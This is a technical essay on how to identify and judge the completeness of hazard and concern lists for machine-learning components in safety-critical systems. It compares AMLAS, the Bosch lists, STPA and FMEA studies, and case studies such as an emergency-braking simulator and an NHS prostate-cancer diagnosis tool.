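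General claims also apply to more systems. Abrecht and colleagues exclude models whose outputs affect their later inputs, so their list doesn't cover the delivery vehicle, whose movements change what its sensors detect next. Imrie and colleagues could adapt AMLAS to this vehicle without changing the scoping stage. Paterson and colleagues report that researchers have applied AMLAS in full to a wildfire alert system, where the hazards are missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

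The delivery vehicle shows that a team can find a specific weakness by following a general rule, without a list of the typical weaknesses of reinforcement learning. AMLAS tells the verification team to look for situations in which the model is likely to fail. In 500 trials with random starting positions, the vehicle reached its goal 60.8% of the time and spent an average of 15.5 time steps per mission in unsafe zones. Both figures were within the limits, which were a minimum of 60% and a maximum of 20 steps. The team then ran 250 trials that started close to an obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, both outside the limits.

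Generality has limits, though. A general claim helps only people who can imagine how it might be false. The data and learning stages can also overlap. In reinforcement learning, engineers design the reward at the learning stage, but the reward influences where the agent goes and therefore what data it collects. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap for future work.

It seems better to leave the claims general and use a property-based list to challenge them. For each claim, the team can go through the concerns that threaten it and ask what evidence would show that they don't apply. The list can then grow, as the Bosch list did, without anyone rewriting the argument.

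### Who is responsible for robustness?

The same concern can end up at different stages under different methods, and robustness is the clearest case.

| Source | Where robustness appears | Who would probably deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ashmore and colleagues | Model learning | Developers |
| Paterson and colleagues (AMLAS) | Requirements, data and verification | Safety engineers, the data team and independent testers |
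| Schnitzer and colleagues | Modelling | Developers |
| Schnitzer | Modelling | Developers, with a group of experts who set the thresholds |
| Abrecht and colleagues (as brittleness) | No stage, but a network characteristic | Whoever the company chooses |

None of these placements is wrong. Ashmore and colleagues treat robustness as a quality of a finished model, so they put it in the stage where the model is made. AMLAS places it at each stage where people work on it. Domain experts decide which conditions the model must withstand, the data team collects images of those conditions, and testers check whether the model works in them.

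The sources also define robustness differently. Schnitzer and colleagues define it as resilience to minor changes in the input. Hawkins and colleagues include flooded roads and failed sensors. The driverless-train study includes weather and lens defects but leaves out deliberate attacks, because its risk analysis found them very unlikely. A developer could add slight noise to the test images, find that the detector still works and mark robustness as complete. This might be reasonable under the first definition, but a safety engineer who reads the word in the AMLAS sense would assume somebody had also tested heavy rain.

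Stage tags can therefore cause trouble when a company uses them to assign work. *AI Hazard Management* has a separate tag for this purpose. It places 19 of the 24 hazards, including lack of robustness, at the level of the AI system and makes the developer mainly responsible for them. But AMLAS requires testers who are independent of the developers. If the developers alone are responsible for robustness, they will choose the conditions the model must handle, train it for those conditions and judge the result, and there may be nobody else to check whether they chose the right conditions.

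It is safer to make one person accountable for each concern throughout the lifecycle and to assign the separate tasks to others. For example, a safety engineer could be accountable for robustness to rain. A domain expert would define "heavy rain", the data team would collect the images, a developer would train the model and an independent tester would measure how often the model misses signs. If the tester found too many misses, the safety engineer would decide whether to collect more data, change the model or keep the car off the road in heavy rain.

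## Do the stages guarantee coverage?

A team that has examined every lifecycle stage may want to claim that its list of concerns is complete, and there is a reasonable argument for this. A machine-learning component has no weaknesses until people start making it, so every weakness must come from something they did or failed to do. If the stages include all of that work, a team that examines every stage should find every weakness.

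Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) give the clearest published version of this argument in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. They divide a safety case into three phases (requirements, testing and operation) and then into 15 steps. For each step, they make one claim about each of five factors (people, tools, methods, materials and environment) and another about the quality of its evidence. This gives at least 150 parts, which they say ensure "exhaustive coverage of safety arguments".

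### The argument in sets

As before, A is the set of concerns that apply, S is the set of stages and L is the list. For each stage s, let Aₛ be the concerns that arise there and Fₛ the concerns that the team finds by examining it. The argument then has two premises:

- A = ⋃ Aₛ, because every concern arises at some stage.
- L = ⋃ Fₛ, because the list contains everything the team finds at any stage.

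L = A only if every concern in A is also in at least one Fₛ. A team can examine a stage and still miss a concern that arises there. In the toy example, the concerns at the data stage included both fog and the school bus, but the team found only fog. Similarly, all fourteen Bosch concerns fit an AMLAS stage, but this doesn't show that a team using AMLAS would find them.

Adding stages doesn't by itself improve coverage. Suppose a team finds 60% of the concerns at each stage, and each concern is visible at only one stage. Coverage is 60% whether there are six stages or sixty, unless the finer division prompts better questions. Overlap between stages helps more. If a concern is visible at three stages and the team has an independent 60% chance of finding it at each, the overall chance is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The same people often examine several stages and overlook the same things each time,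 so the real figure is lower.

A guarantee would need four conditions:

- The stages include all relevant activities.
- No concern arises only from the interaction of stages or from a changing world.
- The questions within each stage are exhaustive.
- The assumptions that one stage passes to another are true.

### Work that no stage includes

Chen and colleagues' framework does not include every relevant activity. Their lifecycle diagram has a phase for developing components, but they fold it into requirements, where the five steps are eliciting, analysing, specifying, checking and managing requirements. They apply the framework to Wayve's AV2.0, a driving system in which a single neural network does everything from perception to control. The training data appear under requirement analysis, but none of the 15 steps is training the network. A team could fill in all 150 parts of the framework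 without asking whether the loss function penalises a missed pedestrian more than a missed parking sign.

Some activities are missing because another company carries them out. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a language model whose owner may update it without notice. A carmaker could examine all its own work and still end up with a new weakness because the owner of the model behind its voice controls changed how the model responds.

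### Interactions and a changing world

A concern can also arise from combining two stages that are each sound. In the stop-sign example, the data should include equal numbers of each sign. Suppose the detector's scores are accurate on such data, so that a sign scored at 0.9 as a stop sign is one 90% of the time and is otherwise a no-entry sign, which is also red and white. If no-entry signs are 20 times as common as stop signs on the road, the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:20, and only about 31% of the signs with that score are stop signs.

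If the car brakes whenever the score exceeds 0.8, it will often brake for no reason. The data team followed the balance rule, and the developers produced a model whose scores were accurate on those data. The integration team chose a threshold that would have worked if the scores had stayed accurate. Somebody has to consider the balance rule and the threshold together to find the concern.

Changes in the world are even harder to find by examining past work. Abrecht and colleagues note that a detector trained before electric scooters appeared would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. If the car's software then assumes a walking speed of 5 km/h, it predicts the rider will move about 3 metres in two seconds, when a rider travelling at 20 km/h would move about 11 metres. Before scooters existed, the detector's developers could at most have listed "new kinds of road user" as a concern,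 which would justify monitoring the roads but wouldn't be enough to fix the detector.

### Questions that miss things

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran an experiment in a London clinic service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting. They gave two teams of five, with the same mix of professions, the same diagram of the service's work, divided into seven steps, to examine. One team spent two hours on SWIFT, the what-if method described earlier, and the other spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA.

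The SWIFT team found 61 risks and the FMEA team found 72. Only 17 of the 61 fully matched a risk on the FMEA list, and another 11 partially matched. For scheduling appointments, the teams found 5 and 13 risks, with no full matches. From the overlap, Potts and colleagues estimated that about 190 risks might exist, so each team had found less than 40% of them. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that all risks were equally easy to find. If some risks were obvious to everyone, the true total is probably higher.

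The different methods and the extra four hours may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups used FMEA on the same process. The groups divided the process into similar steps but identified few of the same risks.

Agreement between teams doesn't prove that their analysis is complete either. In the clinic, the teams agreed most on the step where staff measure how fast a patient's blood clots. Each found five risks there, and four matched. Yet neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries at any point, though both are fairly obvious concerns for a step that requires a blood sample.

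The FMEA team even set aside one concern because it didn't fit the steps. Earlier work had identified patients' understanding of their treatment as a central safety issue, and the team raised it, but only a narrower risk about understanding a new dose reached the list. The diagram also covered only work under the service's direct control, while earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. A team that works by stage should therefore keep an extra row for concerns that have no stage.

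### False assumptions between stages

Even perfect questions can lead to wrong answers if the information from another stage is wrong. In the example from Paterson and colleagues, the data team accepts images from a different camera because its performance and image resolution match those of the car's camera closely enough: the performance is comparable and the resolution is the same. Suppose the car's camera has a wider lens, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, while the other camera has the 1,670-pixel focal length from the earlier pedestrian example. A 75-centimetre sign 80 metres away would be about 9 pixels wide in the car's images, compared with about 16 in the images the team accepted.

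The cameras still have the same resolution, so anyone who checks that part of the record will find it correct. If the verification images also came from the original camera, the detector will pass its tests and then miss distant signs on the road. Each team has relied on the previous team's judgement that the cameras are comparable.

### What iteration, justification and monitoring secure

Defenders of stage-based methods can reply that teams go through the stages more than once. Paterson and colleagues report that Borg and colleagues, who applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, emphasised iteration. Iteration gives a team several chances to find each concern. It would probably reveal the wider lens, because tests with the car's own camera would show the detector missing signs. But a test can reveal a concern only if it includes the relevant condition, and a team that never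 thought of school buses is unlikely to test for them.

Another reply is that anyone can challenge the explicit justifications in the safety case, such as the AMLAS ones discussed earlier. Taylor argues in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not yet investigated. A justification is a good place to record this, because a reviewer can act on a statement such as "We have not considered temporary signs". But a justification can't include a gap that neither the team nor the reviewer has thought of.

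Chen and colleagues also want developers to record defeaters and either refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk. This makes their framework stronger than a checklist. But much of the evidence in their Wayve example consists of CVs, documented procedures and audit reports. Such evidence supports the claim that somebody competent examined each step, but it doesn't show that they found every concern, because a well-qualified test manager who follows an audited procedure can still overlook one.

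Monitoring in operation deals best with a changing world, because it can reveal concerns that didn't exist before release. It can also reveal older ones, like the hazard that users of the prostate-cancer system found in clinical use. Paterson and colleagues describe work by Denney and Pai on aircraft that taxi without a crew, which pairs monitors with recovery actions so the system can respond at once. But people may be exposed to a hazard before anyone finds it. Some failures also leave no trace. If a car misses a stop sign at an empty junction, it may drive on and no one will report an incident.

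### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 accepts an incomplete list as long as the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable (clause 11). Abrecht and colleagues explain that the field monitoring in clause 13 checks the estimate of this risk and identifies new risks as the context changes. In the notation above, a manufacturer has to show that whatever is missing from L causes little enough harm, not that L = A.

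This is possible because the total rate of harmful events can be estimated without knowing their causes. If events occur at random at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λn is 3. If a car drives 3 million kilometres without an event, that is evidence, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million kilometres.

A made-up example shows why this is better than trying to list everything. Suppose a car has 1,000 unlisted scenarios, each causing an event once in a billion kilometres. Together they cause one event per million kilometres. In 3 million kilometres of testing, the team would expect about three events, almost certainly from three different scenarios. Fixing those three would leave 99.7% of the risk. The team would do better to reduce the risk from many scenarios at once, for example by lowering the car's speed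 or adding a second type of sensor.

However, the estimate holds only if the test driving resembles later use and the system stays the same, so retraining the model weakens the evidence. Stricter limits also require much more driving. To support a limit of one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, the car would have to drive 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash, which is hardly practical for every new version. Still, this is the best of the replies because it is the only one that addresses concerns nobody has found.

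### The same test for property-based lists

A property-based list doesn't guarantee coverage either. As with stages, a team can consider a property and still miss concerns that come from it, because a general entry can include a concern without bringing it to mind.

Property-based lists cover a changing world better, since both Bosch lists have an entry for it. But nothing in their structure shows when an area is missing. The 2020 Bosch list looked as complete with nine entries as its replacement did with fourteen, even though it omitted model building.

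A list of stages can be checked against the work people did. If engineers spent six months training a model and the table has no row for training, somebody is likely to notice. This check is useful but not reliable. Chen and colleagues removed the training row by merging development into requirements. Also, a row with one trivial concern looks much like a row that a team has examined thoroughly.

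### What older methods achieve

Safety engineers had the same problem long before machine learning. A HAZOP team applies guide words to each part, or node, of a plant or process. The words are good prompts for thinking of deviations, but the team still has to recognise what could cause each deviation and what would follow. The same accident can often come up under several guide words, so the team has more than one chance to find it.

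Practitioners differ in how much they claim for HAZOP. *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA*, from the consultancy Primatech, stresses that all such methods depend on brainstorming and subjective judgement. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, claims that a good leader and expert team with up-to-date documents will find nearly all major accident scenarios, provided they also analyse procedures such as startup and shutdown. It says that when its studies missed a scenario, the usual reason was that the client had not agreed to include startup or similar work. The company is describing its own service, but the explanation is plausible, and a lifecycle with a missing stage would fail in the same way.

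Choosing nodes is also similar to choosing stages. Primatech explains that there is no unique way to define nodes. Large nodes save time but may cause a team to miss scenarios. Primatech expects different divisions to give equivalent results but concedes that nobody has proven this empirically.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined how well two groups had applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics in hospital. Both groups included the main steps that a researcher had observed, but neither listed failures involving omitted doses, which were the failures most often reported in the hospital trust's incident database.

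STPA can reveal unsafe control actions that arise even when every component works as designed, which makes it a good candidate for finding interactions between stages. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared it with FMEA and fault tree analysis. In the experiment, 21 students in three groups tried to find software safety requirements. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

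| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA outperformed FMEA, by a larger margin than the extra time it took. It might have done better still without the two-hour limit, which its users nearly reached. But the results come from only nine group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis.

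The figures also don't measure how complete any of the methods was. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", but they divide by the number of requirements that the three methods reported, not by the number that existed. The three shares add up to 100%, so they compare how much each method produced and leave out any requirements that all three missed.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which extends STPA to systems that change their own behaviour, acknowledges that it is hard to know whether any hazard analysis finds all causes. The best test would compare an analysis's findings with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime, but such studies are difficult to carry out. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) is probably right to be cautious in calling STPA "arguably more effective" than HAZOP for complex systems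 that use machine learning.

Even systematic methods miss things, so it makes sense to combine methods that start from different places. Potts and colleagues recommend using several, along with records of past incidents. For a learned component, a team could go through the stages, check the result against a property-based list and then use STPA to look for interactions.

### What a stage structure secures

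If the stages match the work, a stage structure lets the team show that it skipped none of them. This guarantee is limited, but it rules out a common cause of failure, since the HAZOP misses described above came mostly from work that nobody analysed.

Each concern can also have an owner and a deadline. For example, the head of the data team might be responsible for fixing "too few images of signs in fog" before training starts. Without a deadline, the team could easily discover the problem after training the model, when fixing it means repeating months of work.

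Finally, the evidence is traceable. Suppose a car drives past a school bus that has its stop sign out. Investigators can look up who examined the data stage, which questions they asked and which images they accepted. If nobody asked what stop signs can be attached to, the company can add that question to the data stage for all its other detectors.

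## Testing a list for what it misses

No method guarantees a complete list, so a team needs a way to estimate what its own list has missed. Published applications of these methods show that people can use them on realistic systems and sometimes find surprising weaknesses, but none measured how many concerns the list left out.

### What applications have shown

The most detailed application of AMLAS is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), which was carried out independently of the people who devised the method. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads and runs only in a simulator. A radar detects objects, and a YOLO model decides from the camera image whether they are pedestrians. A second network then rejects objects that look unlike the training data. A workshop identified two hazards, which were that the car could miss a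 pedestrian or brake for something that isn't one ("ghost braking").

The team allowed at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. On the verification data, the YOLO model alone made about two false detections per 1,000 images, partly because it misclassified pyramids as people. Adding the second network reduced the rate to 0.15 per 1,000, so SMIRK met the requirement.

But the second network also rejected real pedestrians. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, or 3.2% of the images, which was still below the 7% limit. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were men, 203 were children and 13 were women, although each group appeared about equally often in the test images. The team logged partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the second network's poor performance at close range as erroneous behaviour, but not the difference between groups. The cause may simply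 be that a few simulated male figures didn't resemble the training images. SMIRK met every performance requirement, but checking the results by group would have revealed another concern for the list.

The simulator also limits what the tests can reveal. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears in its scenes unless somebody adds it to a script. The detector might encounter a scarecrow or a life-sized advertisement of a person on a real road, but the simulated tests would include one only if the team had already thought of it.

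Paterson and colleagues describe two further applications of AMLAS more briefly. One is the wildfire alert system, whose model is designed to run on board a satellite. Hawkins, Picardi and others built a complete safety argument for it. The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* describes a demonstration system that the team tested in a realistic mission simulator. Such tests can show how the system handles the scenarios the team defined, but not how often it would miss a fire once in orbit, or whether the argument needed a third hazard besides missed fires and false alarms.

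The other is Festor and colleagues' work on the AI Clinician, the sepsis treatment adviser. One group worked out the unsafe treatment scenarios, and Paterson and colleagues mention no second group whose scenarios could have been compared with theirs. Paterson and colleagues are now evaluating AMLAS in more case studies. They expect these to provide qualitative insights into how feasible AMLAS is and how clear the resulting safety cases are, but a clear safety case can still depend on an incomplete list.

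Schnitzer and colleagues applied their list of 24 hazards to a neural network that looks for a kind of ground fault in power grids that can start wildfires. This was closer to a walkthrough than a test. They simulated the process by interviewing the lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totalling four hours, and they report on four of the hazards. They ruled out discriminatory bias because the model uses only voltage and current, and they explain how a team could deal with poor robustness, lack of transparency and data drift. They didn't measure any of these. They conclude that the case showed the framework's effectiveness, which is hard to accept because they had compiled the list with this application in mind.

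For the driverless regional train, Schnitzer worked through three concerns about the component that finds the track in camera images. The resulting requirements are specific, but their thresholds are still symbols. For example, a person must review more than x% of the labels. Schnitzer reports no test results and acknowledges that it is hard to assert that the list of conditions for robustness is complete.

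Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery, and they took measurements. If the estimate is too low, gas could escape from the battery into the passenger compartment. To find concerns, they assigned each safety measure that ISO 26262 lists for sensors either to the network or to a simpler monitor that can block the network's output. This gave three concerns for the network: detecting failures during operation, detecting them with test patterns, and handling out-of-range inputs.

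They then fed the network data in which one bit of an input was stuck at 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors. With a bit stuck at 0, the temperature data changed the most but affected the estimate the least, so looking at the inputs alone would have been misleading. They haven't yet evaluated the monitor.

The case also shows that what a list covers depends on its starting point. Skoglund and colleagues discuss the quality of training data, and whether the data stay valid over time, as issues for any such estimator. Neither is among the three concerns, which came from a table about sensors. The network they tested was trained on six discharge cycles at room temperature, although overcharging is one of the main dangers of a wrong estimate. They believe their results also apply to charging. A team using a property-based list would have seen an entry on insufficient data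 coverage and might have wanted to check that belief.

### A prostate-cancer system in use

The best evidence of what a team can learn after development comes from Paige Prostate Suite, software that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer from tissue samples. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) studied its use at three National Health Service (NHS) trusts for *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*. One model classifies a scanned slide as benign or suspicious. If the slide is suspicious, the software marks the single spot most likely to contain cancer and produces a tissue map that fades out everything else. A second model then grades and measures the cancer. Pathologists click a button to see these results and make the final diagnosis themselves.

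The software already had regulatory approval for use in Britain, and its maker had a hazard log. The researchers nevertheless started again from the hospital's own workflow. A team with clinical, machine-learning and safety backgrounds used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. They applied the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect" to each flow of information and found eight hazards:

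| Hazard | Compared with the maker's log | Among the published examples from use |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses cancer on a slide | Same risk, with a new control | No |
| It reports cancer on a benign slide | Same risk, with a new control | Yes |
| The marked spot is benign, though the slide has cancer | Lower risk | Yes |
| The tissue map leaves out part of the tumour | More specific | No |
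| The tissue map includes benign tissue as well as the tumour | More specific | Yes |
| The tissue map shows only benign tissue | More specific | No |
| The grade differs from the pathologist's | More specific | Yes |
| The results arrive late | Same risk | No |

The four "more specific" hazards all come under one general entry in the maker's log, "false quantification and/or grading for cancer". Three of them concern the tissue map, which the version approved in the United States didn't have. The fourth arises from using the two models together. The software calculates the tumour's length from the map, so if the map is incomplete, the length will be too short. This can happen when a tissue sample is in fragments.

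Jia and colleagues' comparison with the log shows that the maker had an entry broad enough to include the incomplete map, but nobody had described the problem specifically enough for a hospital to look for it. This supports a more modest claim than Paterson and colleagues make when they say the design stages had missed the hazard, or than Jia and colleagues make when they write of new hazards in their conclusion. Jia's team also identified the problem by analysing the workflow, and it isn't among their examples from real patients. Paterson and colleagues count the study as an application of AMLAS, but it isn't strong evidence for AMLAS because Jia and colleagues cite AMLAS only as related work. The study is better evidence for repeating the hazard analysis wherever a system goes into use.

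One possible cause of harm came from the hospital's own systems. The hospital in the example didn't allow the software to see patients' identities, so its systems removed them before sending the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards. A mistake in this process could give one patient another's result, so the hospital's IT specialists created a separate link for each patient's results. The other two hospitals connected the software differently, and one exported images every day for upload to the cloud. A list made at one hospital may therefore be incomplete at another, even though the model is the same.

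The examples from use also helped the team judge how serious the hazards were. For one patient, the software correctly reported cancer on a slide but marked a benign spot, although the tissue map did include the real tumour, which was 0.6 millimetres long. In an earlier study without the map, a pathologist correctly identified cancer on a slide, then saw that the spot marked by the software was benign and changed the diagnosis to benign. Jia and colleagues therefore consider this hazard less risky now that the map exists, but they would raise its severity again if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the tissue.

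They had too little operational data to calculate how often any of the hazards occurs, and they didn't study whether pathologists come to trust the software too much. Oxford University Hospitals announced later results from the same project in *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026). The paper, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, covers 1,613 cases, of which pathologists reported 1,049 with the software's help. When they looked at the software's output only after making their own diagnosis, they changed the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients, and for five of these the change could have affected treatment. The study measured effects on diagnosis, treatment and workflow. These effects are good reasons to use the software, but they don't show whether the list of eight hazards is complete.

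### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares a list one team derived from stages with a list another team derived from properties. A controlled experiment could make this comparison.

The researchers would need a component that has been in use for several years, with incident records that the participants haven't seen. They would assign teams at random to one of three methods: going through the AMLAS claims, going through the fourteen Bosch concerns, or simply asking what could go wrong. Every team would include a developer, a safety engineer and somebody who knows the application, and would have the same documents and number of hours. Assessors who didn't know which method a team had used would compare its list with a reference list of causes from the incident records and any other concerns that experts confirmed.

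The choice of reference list could easily determine the result. If the researchers planted weaknesses taken from the research literature, the Bosch list would already contain many of them, giving teams that used it an advantage. Incident records are fairer, though they omit failures that nobody noticed. The assessors should also report severe concerns separately, because a method that produces many trivial concerns could otherwise score best.

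Such an experiment would need many teams. Suppose teams find 60% of the concerns on average with one method and 50% with another, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between teams using the same method. The researchers would need about 36 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference were 20 points, about ten teams per method would be enough. The researchers would need fewer teams if each team used different methods on different components.

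### A second team

A company can test its own list before this experiment is done. It can ask a second team, which hasn't seen the list, to derive one from the same description of the component and its ODD. The company should compare the two lists before merging them.

SMIRK's developers did something similar when they inspected their requirements and data specifications. Each reviewer spent two weeks noting problems alone, and then they met to compare findings. If they had met first, an early comment about fog, for example, could have focused everyone on weather problems.

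The second team should include people whose knowledge differs from the first team's. In the prostate study, the pathology department's IT manager helped identify how the software could fail to receive or return a slide. A company that can't afford a full second team could have two outsiders repeat the analysis of one stage, preferably one where the first team found little.

Suppose the second team finds 20 concerns that apply to the component, and 14 of them are on the first list. This suggests that the first list covers about 70% of the applicable concerns. But 20 is a small sample, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

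Comparing the list with a published one takes less work, but it tests the list only if the first team didn't use the published one as a source. The sensor table and the training-data issues in the battery study show how useful a list with a different starting point can be. Some entries on the published list won't apply, and the first list may already include others under different names. The rest are concerns that the team missed.

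### Estimating what both lists miss

The overlap between two lists can also help estimate how many concerns are on neither. Biologists use the same reasoning, known as capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake, N. They catch n₁ fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch n₂ fish and find that m of them have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, its share of marked fish, m/n₂, should be close to the share in the whole lake, n₁/N. N is therefore about n₁n₂/m.

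In software inspection, the "fish" are faults that reviewers find separately in the same document. Borg and colleagues used capture-recapture in this way to estimate how much work remained on SMIRK's requirements. For small numbers, a corrected formula is more accurate and still works when the lists have nothing in common:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

The 2024 Bosch list has 14 concerns and the list by Schnitzer and colleagues has 24. If they shared 10, a number assumed here for illustration, the two lists together would contain 14 + 24 − 10 = 28 different concerns. The estimated total would be 15 × 25/11 − 1, or about 33, so about five concerns would be on neither list. Even if everything else about the method were right, the estimated total would have a margin of error of about seven.

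The method assumes that the two lists are independent. Lists that draw on the same literature share more entries than independent lists would, which raises m and makes the estimate too low. The two lists in the example are not independent, because eight of Schnitzer and colleagues' hazards draw on the 2020 Bosch list.

Suppose that eight of the ten shared concerns come from this common source. Those eight aren't evidence of how often two independent teams would find the same concern, so the calculation should leave them out. The lists then have 6 and 16 concerns, with two shared, which gives an estimated total of about 39. Adding the eight back gives about 47. The estimated number of concerns on neither list has risen from about five to about 19, although the lists haven't changed.

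Differences in how easy concerns are to find have the same effect, because two teams will tend to agree on the obvious ones.

The estimate can also be too high. SMIRK's reviewers each worked from a particular perspective based on their expertise. This is a good way to find more problems, but it tends to inflate the estimate because reviewers who look for different things find fewer of the same problems. A stage-based list and a property-based list could have the same problem. A total based on their overlap becomes less reliable the more a team designs the lists to complement each other.

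Differing levels of detail can spoil the count as well. Suppose one team lists 10 concerns and another lists 12. They agree on four. The first team also has an entry for "poor visibility", while the second has separate entries for fog, rain, glare and darkness. There are at least three ways to count these:

| Treatment of "poor visibility" | First list | Second list | Shared | Estimated total | On neither list |
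|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four specific entries count as one | 10 | 9 | 5 | 17 | 3 |
| The broad entry counts as four | 13 | 12 | 8 | 19 | 2 |
| The broad entry matches none of them | 10 | 12 | 4 | 28 | 10 |

The same thing happens with real lists. For the London clinic experiment, the corrected formula gives about 250 risks in total if only full matches count, and about 155 if partial matches count too.

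The teams should therefore agree on a rule for matching entries before they compare their lists. One reasonable rule is that two entries match if the same evidence would settle both. Someone outside both teams should apply it, and the report should give the range of results rather than a single number. Low overlap is a good reason to keep looking, but high overlap is only weak evidence that the lists are nearly complete. The estimate also counts all concerns equally, so if about five are missing, they could all be minor or could include one that kills somebody.

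### Reviewing incidents

A team can also test its list against past incidents, which may reveal failures that a second team might miss too. In the antibiotics study, for example, hospital records showed omitted doses, a failure that both FMEA groups had left out. The team can collect incidents from its earlier products and from similar systems elsewhere, find the cause of each, and check whether its list includes that cause.

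This test is too easy to pass in hindsight. After a car has missed a hand-held stop sign, "insufficient coverage of the ODD" looks like a match, even if that entry never led anyone to think of hand-held signs. An entry should count only if the team had already used it to write a question, requirement or test that would probably have revealed the cause. By this standard, the general entry in Paige's hazard log would count as a match for an incomplete tissue map only if somebody had also written a test for such maps.

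The incidents also have to be ones that weren't used to write the list. Teams naturally draw concerns from past incidents, but an incident that led to an entry isn't evidence that the list is good. A simple solution is to set aside a random sample of the incidents at the start and have someone who isn't writing the list keep them until it is finished.

If the list passes on 30 out of 30 such incidents, the team can be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 10% of similar ones. This result applies only to the kinds of failure that people notice and report, and only to similar systems. Records from cars with human drivers, for example, may contain few of the mistakes that a learned detector makes.

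### Tracking new concerns in operation

After release, the team can record every new concern and how much the system had been used by then. It should also note how the concern was found, whether the list already had an entry for it, and how specific that entry was. If new concerns keep appearing at the same rate, the original list was probably far from complete. A falling rate is more encouraging if people are still looking as hard as before.

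Jia and colleagues suggest recording all of the prostate system's outputs, the pathologists' final decisions, and their reasons whenever they disagree with the system. A hospital can use these records to estimate the chance that the next error will be of a kind it has never seen, by dividing the number of kinds of error seen exactly once by the total number of errors. If the records show 200 errors and four kinds have occurred only once, the chance is about 2%.

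A long period without new concerns also supports only a limited claim. If none of the 1,049 cases reported with the software's help had revealed a new kind of hazard, the hospitals could be 95% confident that fewer than about one case in 350 reveals one. A laboratory that handles 2,000 cases a year could still see five or six such cases annually.

Recording disagreements won't reveal cases where the software is wrong and the pathologist accepts its answer. These could become more common if pathologists come to rely on the software. A hospital can look for them by having a second pathologist, who hasn't seen the software's output, re-examine a random sample of the cases where the first pathologist and the software agreed. Similarly, the carmaker can have people watch randomly chosen stretches of video in which the car reported nothing unusual.
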